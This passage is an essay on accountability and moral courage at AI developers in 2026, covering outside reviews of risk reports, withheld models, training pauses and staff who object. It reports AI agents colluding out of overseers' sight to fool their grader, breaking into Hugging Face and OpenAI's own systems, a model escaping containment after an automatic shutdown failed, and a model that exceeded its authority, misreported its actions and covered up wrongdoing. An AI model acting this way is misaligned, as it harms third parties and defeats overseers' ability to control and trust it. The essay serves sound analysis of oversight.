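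Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released a practice report on the risk that Anthropic's models would act against their developer's intentions, together with a review by METR. METR reviewed another such report in March 2026. In May it published its review of one section of the first Risk Report under the new policy. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic was not required to arrange this review, because it did not consider the model highly capable.

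METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Even if all 16 had chosen it, their answers would have been consistent with a risk of almost one in two. Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic followed up with those five. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own tests and because the public had been using the model for months with no credible report of it automating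 a field of research.

The questioning had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey. But customers already had the model when METR began its official review on 6 March. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. METR accepted this condition because the process was still a trial, but it wants to avoid such a veto in future. Anthropic didn't use the veto and made no redactions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a reviewer publish criticism it could have suppressed, though readers would probably never have heard of a review that it did suppress.

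The next Risk Report, in August, shows how much a company can disclose by itself and what is missing when it does. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its filters against biological weapons had not run for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled the filters had also disabled logging, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts, where it found no clearly concerning misuse. It admitted that its February report had overlooked these platforms, and retroactively raised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low".

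The Trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report, but Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review part of the draft and published Claude's complaints. One was that the company had redacted an incident from which readers could have learned a good deal about how its models behave. Publishing the complaints was admirable, but Claude is hardly an independent reviewer when the company trains it and can retrain it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this one had changed his mind because it disclosed so much that Anthropic could have withheld. He also thought that the Trust should request a review next time, and there seems to be little reason not to.

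### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, before anyone had decided to release the model mainly responsible. The decision at issue was therefore to run many copies of a very persistent model in an environment that did not contain them. Several bodies with very different powers have since taken an interest.

OpenAI first explained itself to the public. It published an account of the incident, revealed more at the Black Hat security conference in August, and released a technical report later that month. At Black Hat it disclosed that its agents, models working by themselves on long tasks, had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they had gone on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after Hugging Face shut them out. These admissions were damaging, but OpenAI decided what to disclose and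 when.

On 29 July it also agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for three outside researchers to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. Around 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an oversight, and they worked together on ways to fool the program that graded them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently hoping to learn how the grading worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

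The investigators had good access in some respects. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and they questioned nine of its researchers. Most of the records lacked a small part of what the agent had done, and they were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. When the investigators complained of gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set of records, and they revised their report substantially. Further questions from a forum can make a great difference, and nobody has the chance to ask them when an organisation only publishes a statement.

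OpenAI also limited the investigation by choosing the dates it would cover, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to its own systems. The parties agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI had asked for one of these, whether the design of the test contributed to the misbehaviour. It was worth asking, though the answer could also shift some of the blame to whoever designed the test. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier argued for investigating root causes too, which it said could take weeks or months. So the investigators judged the agents, which were not the actor in Bovens's terms,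 much more than the company that had deployed them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the broad terms of the engagement. METR could tell readers whether anything important had been removed, and said that nothing had been, except where the text noted it. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. The investigators also worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outside investigators again. They acknowledged that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions.

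A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted it to offer the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. The comparison is a good one because air-crash investigators do not need the airline's permission to start, and the airline cannot edit their findings.

California's lawsuit could address the questions that METR had to leave alone. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). In an American civil case each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, so OpenAI's managers may have to explain who approved the test and what they knew about earlier misbehaviour.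 A court can also impose consequences. But it decides only whether OpenAI broke the law, and a company can be careless without doing so. Such cases take years, and if the parties settle, OpenAI may never have to give the public a full explanation.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps before the end of the month.

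The Commission may not get far with the July attack, because its powers took effect about three weeks after the attack ended. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) also describes an argument by some lawyers that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the exemption would protect OpenAI best in this case, since it never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. That would be an odd result, because Hugging Face suffered the break-in whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model.

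| Forum | Duty to explain | Questions | Judgement | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public, through OpenAI's disclosures | Largely voluntary | Anyone may ask, but OpenAI need not reply | Informal | Loss of trust or custom |
| METR and Redwood Research | By agreement | Seven agreed questions, with follow-ups | On the agents' behaviour, not the safeguards | None of their own |
| The court hearing California's suit | Compulsory | Yes, including under oath | On whether OpenAI broke the law | Possible, if California wins |
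| The European Commission | Compulsory where the AI Act applies | Yes | On compliance with the Act | Fines or limits on sales |

Voluntary accountability is faster. METR's investigation appeared within seven weeks of the attack, while the bodies that can punish OpenAI had reached no judgement by early December. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that developers could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments, so other companies needed to know quickly what had gone wrong. The danger is that people will accept the quick account before anybody has examined the decisions behind the test.

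### Questioning that a company could avoid

On one view, accountability is not a virtue because courts and regulators impose it. A company that answers a judge's questions because it must shows no more virtue than a driver who pulls over when the police signal. This objection is correct about legal compulsion. People will learn something about OpenAI's conduct from California's suit, but not from OpenAI's appearance in court.

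The philosopher C. Stephen Evans defends accountability as a virtue in *Living Accountably* (2022). He thinks that an accountable person welcomes answering to those with a legitimate claim to ask, rather than merely tolerating it. An organisation with this disposition would seek out questions it could have avoided. It need not answer everyone, since a rival seeking trade secrets has no such claim, but people its product may harm usually do.

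By that standard, OpenAI and Anthropic both deserve some credit. No law obliged OpenAI to give METR its agents' unedited reasoning, or Anthropic to commission a review that found fault with its survey. Both companies, along with Google and Meta, also let METR assess the danger from AI agents they used internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But a company can have selfish reasons for inviting questions. OpenAI's agents had attacked another firm, which could give its own account, and an outside investigation was likely to look better than silence. Anthropic's August disclosures are perhaps stronger evidence, because outsiders might never have found the missing filters. Still, a company about to sell shares may also prefer to disclose bad news early.

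Accountability depends largely on how much control the company gives up over the questioning. A company that chooses a respected investigator gives up little if it also chooses the period, approves the questions and can delete the answers. OpenAI gave up some control when it called in the investigators a second and third time after they had criticised its data. Anthropic would give up more if its reviewers reported before a release and the board had to respond to them publicly.

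Relying on companies to volunteer also means that the public learns least about those least willing to answer. And it means that investigators have to keep on good terms with the companies they investigate, as METR described. A legal right of access would remove both problems. Agreeing to an investigation would then no longer be evidence of good character, but the way a company answered still could be. Its lawyers could answer each question as narrowly as possible, or its managers could tell the investigators about a failure that nobody had thought to ask about.

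## Moral courage to withhold or halt a product

Managers who disclose a failure that no investigator had asked about risk lawsuits and lost customers. Withholding a finished product can cost a company far more, because it has already spent money building it and a rival may be about to sell something similar. People often call decisions to withhold a product courageous. OpenAI and Anthropic have made several that might qualify, the first in 2019 and the rest in 2026, each time giving safety as the reason.

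### Three conditions

If *moral courage* is doing what one judges right despite a serious cost or threat to oneself, an organisation's decision must meet three conditions to count as morally courageous:

1. The organisation judges that the action is right, on reasonable grounds.
2. It faces a serious cost or threat, and knows this.
3. It acts because the action is right.

The first condition allows for mistakes. A developer that withholds a model for fear of an attack may later learn that no attack was likely, but the decision can still have been brave if the fear was reasonable at the time.

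The second condition requires the organisation itself to expect a net loss. If a hospital withdraws a program that was catching tumours, patients may suffer, but their suffering doesn't make the managers brave. A company that expects to give up $50 million in sales and gain $80 million worth of goodwill doesn't meet the condition, because it expects to come out ahead. A loss that the company didn't foresee when it decided doesn't count, because it took no courage to accept.

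The third condition is about motive. Few organisations have only one motive, so requiring a pure one would rule out nearly all of them. A fairer test is whether the moral reason would have been enough without a lawsuit to avoid or praise to win. An organisation need not feel fear, but its way of deciding must recognise the threat and still give the moral reason more weight.

### What looks like courage

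In the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle lists several kinds of conduct that people mistake for courage. Citizen soldiers may stand firm because the law punishes deserters and their neighbours honour the brave. Professional soldiers may stand firm because they know from experience that the danger is small, then run when it turns out to be large. Some people expect to win because they have won often before, and others don't realise they are in danger. Most of these kinds of conduct have equivalents in companies.

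Holding a product back because a rule requires it is compliance, and it takes no courage if breaking the rule would bring a heavy penalty. Safety frameworks are a less clear case, because companies write the rules themselves and their executives can usually interpret or change them. Keeping to such a rule when it hurts the business can take courage, much as keeping a promise can.

Prudence, in the everyday sense of self-interest, is harder to tell apart from courage. Suppose a company would earn $100 million by releasing a model now, but sees a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would cost it $3 billion in damages. Its expected loss is $150 million, so it waits. If a new law capped its damages at $1 billion, the expected loss would fall to $50 million and the company would release the model, whereas a company that cared about the public would keep waiting because the danger to the public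 had not changed.

Withholding a product can bring a developer publicity, much like the honours that Aristotle's citizens hoped to win by facing danger. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to sell also tells customers and investors how powerful the model is, and may gain more from the announcement than it loses in sales.

Reckless people accept losses, as courageous people do, but without judging well whether those losses are justified. In Plato's *Laches*, a general proposes that courage is endurance, and Socrates gets him to admit that foolish endurance is not courage. A start-up would show foolish endurance if it withdrew its only product, an assistant for booking medical appointments, because it sometimes misspelt patients' names. The company would go bankrupt, and the clinics would lose a useful service.

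### Releasing a product against public alarm

Courage can also require keeping a product in use. Suppose a trial has shown that the hospital's ranking program misses fewer emergencies than nurses do alone. A patient dies after receiving a low ranking, the local newspaper campaigns against the program, and councillors demand that the hospital switch it off. The chief executive believes more patients would die without it, so she keeps it running and explains why, knowing that she may lose her job. She meets all three conditions, and it would have been cowardly to give in to the campaign and switch the program off.

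Launching a product rarely takes moral courage, because a launch usually makes the developer money and much of the danger falls on other people. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after concluding that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company had a moral argument for the release, having written in August that models like Astra should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. It also faced public alarm. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes warnings from former researchers and resignations by employees. But so many customers wanted Astra that OpenAI ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI may well have been right to release the model, but it is hard to see what serious sacrifice it made by doing so.

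### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of writing in fluent English, but declined to publish the full version, saying it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. AI researchers normally published their models at the time. OpenAI first released a version less than a tenth of the size, followed by larger ones in May and August, and shared the model with selected researchers who were studying misuse.

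OpenAI published the full model in November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay was protecting hardly anybody, because two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own full-sized copy in August. No great wave of machine-written propaganda followed, which suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the danger. But its fear wasn't unreasonable, since nobody had released such a fluent model before.

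It is more doubtful whether OpenAI met the second condition. It had no product to sell in 2019, so it gave up no revenue. It did lose some standing among other researchers, many of whom accused it of hype and complained that they could not check its results. This mattered because OpenAI recruited from the same community and had openness in its name. But the decision also made GPT-2 famous. Newspapers around the world described it as too dangerous to release, and OpenAI may have gained more from the attention than it lost, whether or not it intended to.

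### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic reasoned that this skill would help defenders but could also speed up attacks if everyone had the model. It therefore set up Project Glasswing, which offered access to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, so that defenders could use these abilities first.

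Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had assessed the model under that policy and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. By its own account, then, no rule required the decision, which is an important point in Anthropic's favour. But this reflects less well on the policy, which would apparently have let the company sell to anyone a model that it considered too dangerous for general use, leaving the public's protection to the discretion of Anthropic's leaders.

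Anthropic could have sold Mythos with filters against misuse, opened access in stages, or kept the model entirely to itself. It chose to give access to a small group of partners, and so gave up general sales of a model far more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, its best until then. This probably cost Anthropic substantial revenue, though nobody outside the company can say how much, and Opus 4.6 was still earning money. Anthropic's staff had also been using early versions of Mythos since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. The company therefore still benefited from Mythos, and took on some of its risks, while withholding it from the public.

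Anthropic could also be accused of hype over Mythos, as OpenAI was over GPT-2. The system card runs to more than 240 pages and includes benchmark scores for a model that hardly anyone could use. In Anthropic's defence, its claims were specific, and it let outside groups, including government bodies, test the model. The card also describes reckless actions by early versions and cases in which the model covered up its own wrongdoing, which few advertisers would mention. But a true claim about a model's power is an even better advertisement than a false one, so the card's accuracy does not show why Anthropic withheld the model. The publicity also offset some of what Anthropic gave up by doing so. Only its leaders know whether they would have made the same decision without the attention.

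Anthropic planned to use what it learned from Mythos when releasing later models and their safeguards. By November it had a newer public model, Claude Fable 5.2, against which OpenAI compared its latest release, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Anthropic remained among the leading developers despite holding Mythos back.

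### OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026

Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. When it announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while staff studied smaller ones. OpenAI said safeguards had to stay ahead of the models' abilities. It could instead have repaired the fault that let the models out and carried on training.

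OpenAI's own framework required the slowdown on Astra, Axios reported. But in August the company had not yet established that the model reached the Critical threshold, so it acted a little before it strictly had to. The two-week pause went further because it covered more than Astra, and the company wrote that it now needed an approach that extended beyond the framework.

The pause came at a bad time commercially. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, relays reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion between the first and second quarters while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI was falling behind Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the pause would affect later releases but that new models would still arrive soon,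 and Astra went on sale sixteen days after the announcement. The new monitoring may prove more expensive than the two-week pause, because it is ongoing and OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitors.

Some of the online commenters whom 刘 quotes called the pause marketing, and another suggested that laboratories might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. The announcement is consistent with either suspicion, that OpenAI was exaggerating its models' strength or that it was hiding their weakness. In July, OpenAI had kept its report on a misbehaving internal model off its official account because it feared that readers would take it for self-promotion, according to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. In August, however, Altman himself wrote on X that the field would have to coordinate on safety standards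 but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as Zahn and O'Callaghan (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*.

On 20 September another research model found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. Thubron (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within fifteen minutes and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools.

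OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier training (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). That was six days after the announcement and eleven after the escape.

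By then OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to stop. Lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down, the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and another escape during training would have been very hard to explain. But President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so a conspicuous pause may have carried a political risk. Pausing training also loses a company less money when computing capacity is scarce, if it can use the idle machines to serve customers. The shortage that Siddiqui described was only two weeks old, though there is no evidence that OpenAI used its machines this way.

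OpenAI's best claim to courage in September may be its less-noticed decision not to resume training the model that escaped. It plans to start a new training run instead, with more work on alignment. Repairing the filter and continuing the old run would have been cheaper, and most outsiders would never have known.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI said that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it reported its actions truthfully (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1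 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

Journalists disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont (2026) called it a delay in the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) used a phrase that could mean either a delay or a cancellation. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) treated it as a cancellation, as did Gangwar, following the Wall Street Journal. The difference affects the cost, since a company that delays a model can still sell it later.

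Events mostly support the second version. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and compared its scores and prices with those of GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that 6.1 Astra never went on sale. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol did go on sale, since Newsroom America reports that its successor has the same prices. OpenAI therefore withheld one model of that generation and sold another. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Astra as the model for customers' hardest projects, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on deception. Judging whether the faults are gone would require comparing 6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra on the two evaluations that 6.1 Astra failed, because a new version number is not evidence of a fix.

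Customers got the next Astra between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October it would have launched. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion a quarter, or about $515 million a week. If a better flagship would have raised that by 5 per cent, an invented but not unreasonable figure, the delay cost OpenAI roughly $60 million to $170 million. Even the higher figure is hardly more than 1 per cent of the quarter's operating loss. The cost would be much higher if large customers left for a rival in October and stayed there.

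OpenAI could have offered 6.1 Astra to a small group of testers, as it had with Astra's hacking abilities, or sold it with extra monitoring. Prudence explains much of its decision to do neither. Businesses may not want an agent that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did, and the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump. But the model's persistence was a selling point, and the fault was a decline on two internal evaluations that no outsider would have seen. Publicity is a weaker explanation here than it was for Mythos, because news that a new model is more deceptive than the old one impresses few customers.

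This could have been brave even if it was no more than OpenAI's duty, just as a sentry who stays at her post under fire is both doing her duty and being brave. In September, Andrea Baronchelli made a point similar to the objection that it was only a duty, comparing the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Konzelmann Ziv would probably withhold credit for the same reason. A better objection is that OpenAI risked fairly little.

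### Which conditions the cases meet

| Decision | Judged right, on reasonable grounds | Serious cost to the company | Acted for that reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes, on thin evidence | Doubtful, with no sales to lose and much fame to gain | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, on strong evidence | Probably, less the value of the publicity | Unknown, though no rule required it |
| OpenAI's August slowdown | Yes | Probably, in delays and lasting monitoring costs | Unknown, and its own rules required part of it |
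| OpenAI's September pause | Yes | Small for the pause, larger for the abandoned model | Unknown, under heavy outside pressure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Moderate, with the older Astra still on sale | Unknown, though publicity explains little |

The first column is based on what the companies said they believed, but their tests and the summer's incidents make those beliefs credible. Outsiders could judge the second column much better if developers published estimates of what a delay had cost them. OpenAI has described that cost only as "great". The third column would need evidence that companies seldom release, such as minutes showing what the executives discussed and whether anyone asked how long they would wait if a rival launched first. Even minutes might be misleading, because people who expect a lawsuit are careful about what they write down.

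Withholding Mythos was perhaps the most courageous of the five decisions, because Anthropic's rules allowed it to sell the model and it gave up general sales of its most capable product. Of the five, that decision also brought the company the most flattering publicity. In none of the five cases did a developer withdraw a product that customers already paid for and relied on, which is what the hospital would have to do if it switched off its ranking program in January.

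These decisions also depended on people rarely named in the announcements. According to Beaumont, the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra came from OpenAI's own researchers, so somebody had to tell managers planning an October launch that the new model was less trustworthy than the one it would replace.

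## Staff who object, and organisations that listen to them

The OpenAI researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra persuaded their managers, but two other employees had less success. Months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face, they emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

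Leaders can only show courage about a danger they know of, and they often learn of it from someone junior who could lose a lot by raising it. How a company treats staff who object therefore affects whether it stops a dangerous release.

### How a warning reaches a decision

The two employees easily reached OpenAI's top executives and got an answer. But the executives were trying to keep to a launch schedule, and their answer was about that schedule rather than whether the monitoring was good enough. Nobody with less interest in the launch date had to consider the warning. Executives presumably receive plenty of warnings that come to nothing, and newspapers seldom report those. Still, a release date would have been a poor answer to a question about monitoring even if the tests had gone perfectly.

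Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can raise a concern about how the company applies it, and OpenAI promises to investigate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more demanding procedure for its staff. An employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel examines it, and the employee may suggest one of the members. A senior manager then has to decide in writing. The manager can reject the objection but has to give reasons to somebody who knows the subject, and the employee can appeal.

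A company could go further and let any employee block a release, but a large company would then almost never release anything. If each of 1,000 employees independently had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a given model, about ten would do so each time, and the chance that nobody would is about 1 in 23,000. It makes more sense to let many people stop something briefly and only a few stop it for long. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who sees a defect can pull a cord, and the line halts unless a team leader quickly sorts out the problem. A developer could likewise let any engineer suspend a test for an hour, which would do far less harm than an attack on another company.

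### Brave staff or easy objections

Two hypothetical hospitals, Hilltop and Riverside, use the same program to rank emergency patients. At Hilltop, the last nurse who complained about the program was put on night shifts for the winter. Another nurse sees it misjudge several patients and tells the chief executive anyway, expecting the same treatment. At Riverside, any nurse can suspend the program by phoning the duty manager, who must investigate and reply by the next day. A nurse there phones between seeing patients and treats the call as a routine part of the job.

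The Hilltop nurse shows more moral courage, since her colleague at Riverside risks nothing. On the summative account, a hospital full of nurses like her would be braver than Riverside. But it seems odd to give Hilltop credit for courage that its staff need only because it punishes them. At Riverside, the hospital bears the burden of an objection instead of the nurse. Whenever a nurse phones, it has to go back to ranking patients by hand, sometimes for a false alarm. If it knows this and accepts it for the patients' sake, it comes close to showing moral courage as an organisation.

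Riverside is also more likely to find out about a fault. Suppose ten nurses notice one, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of speaking up. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is about 99.9 per cent. If only one person notices, as may often happen with an obscure fault in a model, the chances are 5 and 50 per cent.

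The organisational psychologist Amy Edmondson uses the term *psychological safety* for a team's shared belief that its members can speak up without punishment or humiliation. In the 1990s she compared hospital teams, expecting the best-led ones to make the fewest mistakes with medicines. Those teams reported the most mistakes, apparently because their staff were not afraid to report them. An AI developer with many recorded objections from its staff may likewise be functioning better than one with none.

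Riverside therefore seems the more virtuous organisation, as long as the duty manager doesn't switch the program back on every time. Its procedure makes it easy for nurses to object, but the manager may still need courage, which Hagendorff calls fortitude, to disappoint the chief executive on a crowded night. A new chief executive could also abolish the phone line, and Riverside would then need nurses like the one at Hilltop.

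### Values in five technology companies

*Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (Maile, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence about what makes objecting easier. The team, from Oxford and two other universities, interviewed 30 employees of five technology businesses in the UK: a multinational internet provider, two large software companies, a digital services provider and a small recruitment start-up. Thirteen were engineers and nine were senior managers or directors. The interviews took place online between June 2021 and March 2022 and lasted about an hour each.

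The researchers had set out to learn which character strengths matter for ethical leadership. Interviewees talked so much about their companies' official values that these became the subject. The lead author sorted what they said into three themes and refined them with the rest of the team:

- **"A lot of really, really good shiny examples".** Employees learn what a value means from colleagues of any rank who act on it, and from corridor talk about those who don't.
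- **Values should "talk the walk".** A company's stated values should truthfully describe how people there already behave.
- **"You can't have a value if you don't believe in it fully".** Employees act on the company's values when these match their own.

Challenging the status quo was one of the companies' shared values. Interviewees said it let them ask naive questions and disagree with their leaders, and one said people "constantly are calling out decisions". Another stressed that "you have to feel safe" to ask a question without anyone laughing. Maile and colleagues conclude that technology companies can encourage moral conduct by using their values well.

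The study is weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on a contact at each company to find interviewees, that phrases such as "character strengths" may have invited flattering answers, and that they collected their data before ChatGPT appeared. They also relied on people's accounts of their own conduct, and had no comparison group of companies whose staff ignored the official values. Only two interviewees were openly sceptical: a founder who called values "corporatey things" and a graduate recruit who thought there was little substance behind the right words.

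The interviewees also described hardly any conflict. One had never had to refuse an order and had never had a manager insist on ignoring a concern. The study therefore cannot show what happens when staff raise challenges that would stop a launch, which are much harder to tolerate than naive questions.

A close match between personal and company values also has a drawback. Several interviewees said that people who did not share the values would leave, and these may be the people most likely to object. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one such departure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His post went viral, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon published an essay urging the industry to slow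 down. Coxon may have had more influence by leaving than by staying, but Anthropic lost somebody willing to disagree with it.

### What speaking up has cost at OpenAI

In 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the terms.

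That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They explained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

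1. Do not forbid or punish criticism about risks.
2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Support open criticism by staff, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

More recent disputes at OpenAI have been about why someone lost a job. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the discrimination.

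Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and nothing in writing, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for earlier work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

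OpenAI answered that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once, and not only in dealing with outside evaluators. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had published, which urged the company to keep working with outside researchers.

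Outsiders cannot tell who is right. An employer may have good reasons not to publish its evidence against former staff, but OpenAI could give the three former employees detailed written reasons and let someone independent examine them. Even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, their former colleagues have seen people who worked with outside investigators lose their jobs without an explanation they can check. Nolan (2026) concluded more broadly in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers, a request he was free to refuse.

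AI developers have good reasons to require confidentiality. They hold model weights, hacking techniques and customers' private conversations, and an employee who published exactly how a model escaped might help someone repeat it. Colleagues may speak less frankly in meetings if they expect to read their words in a newspaper. Companies will be slower to show their records to investigators if they cannot trust staff to respect the terms. These are reasons to limit who hears a warning and in how much detail, but not to keep it from everyone who could act on it. A promise never to criticise a former employer is even harder to defend, because people can criticise a company without revealing its secrets.

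### Whistleblower laws

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has barred AI developers from punishing covered employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a danger to the public that they reasonably believe comes from a catastrophic risk. The Act also protects these employees if they report that the company has broken it. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and regularly share the reports with their directors.

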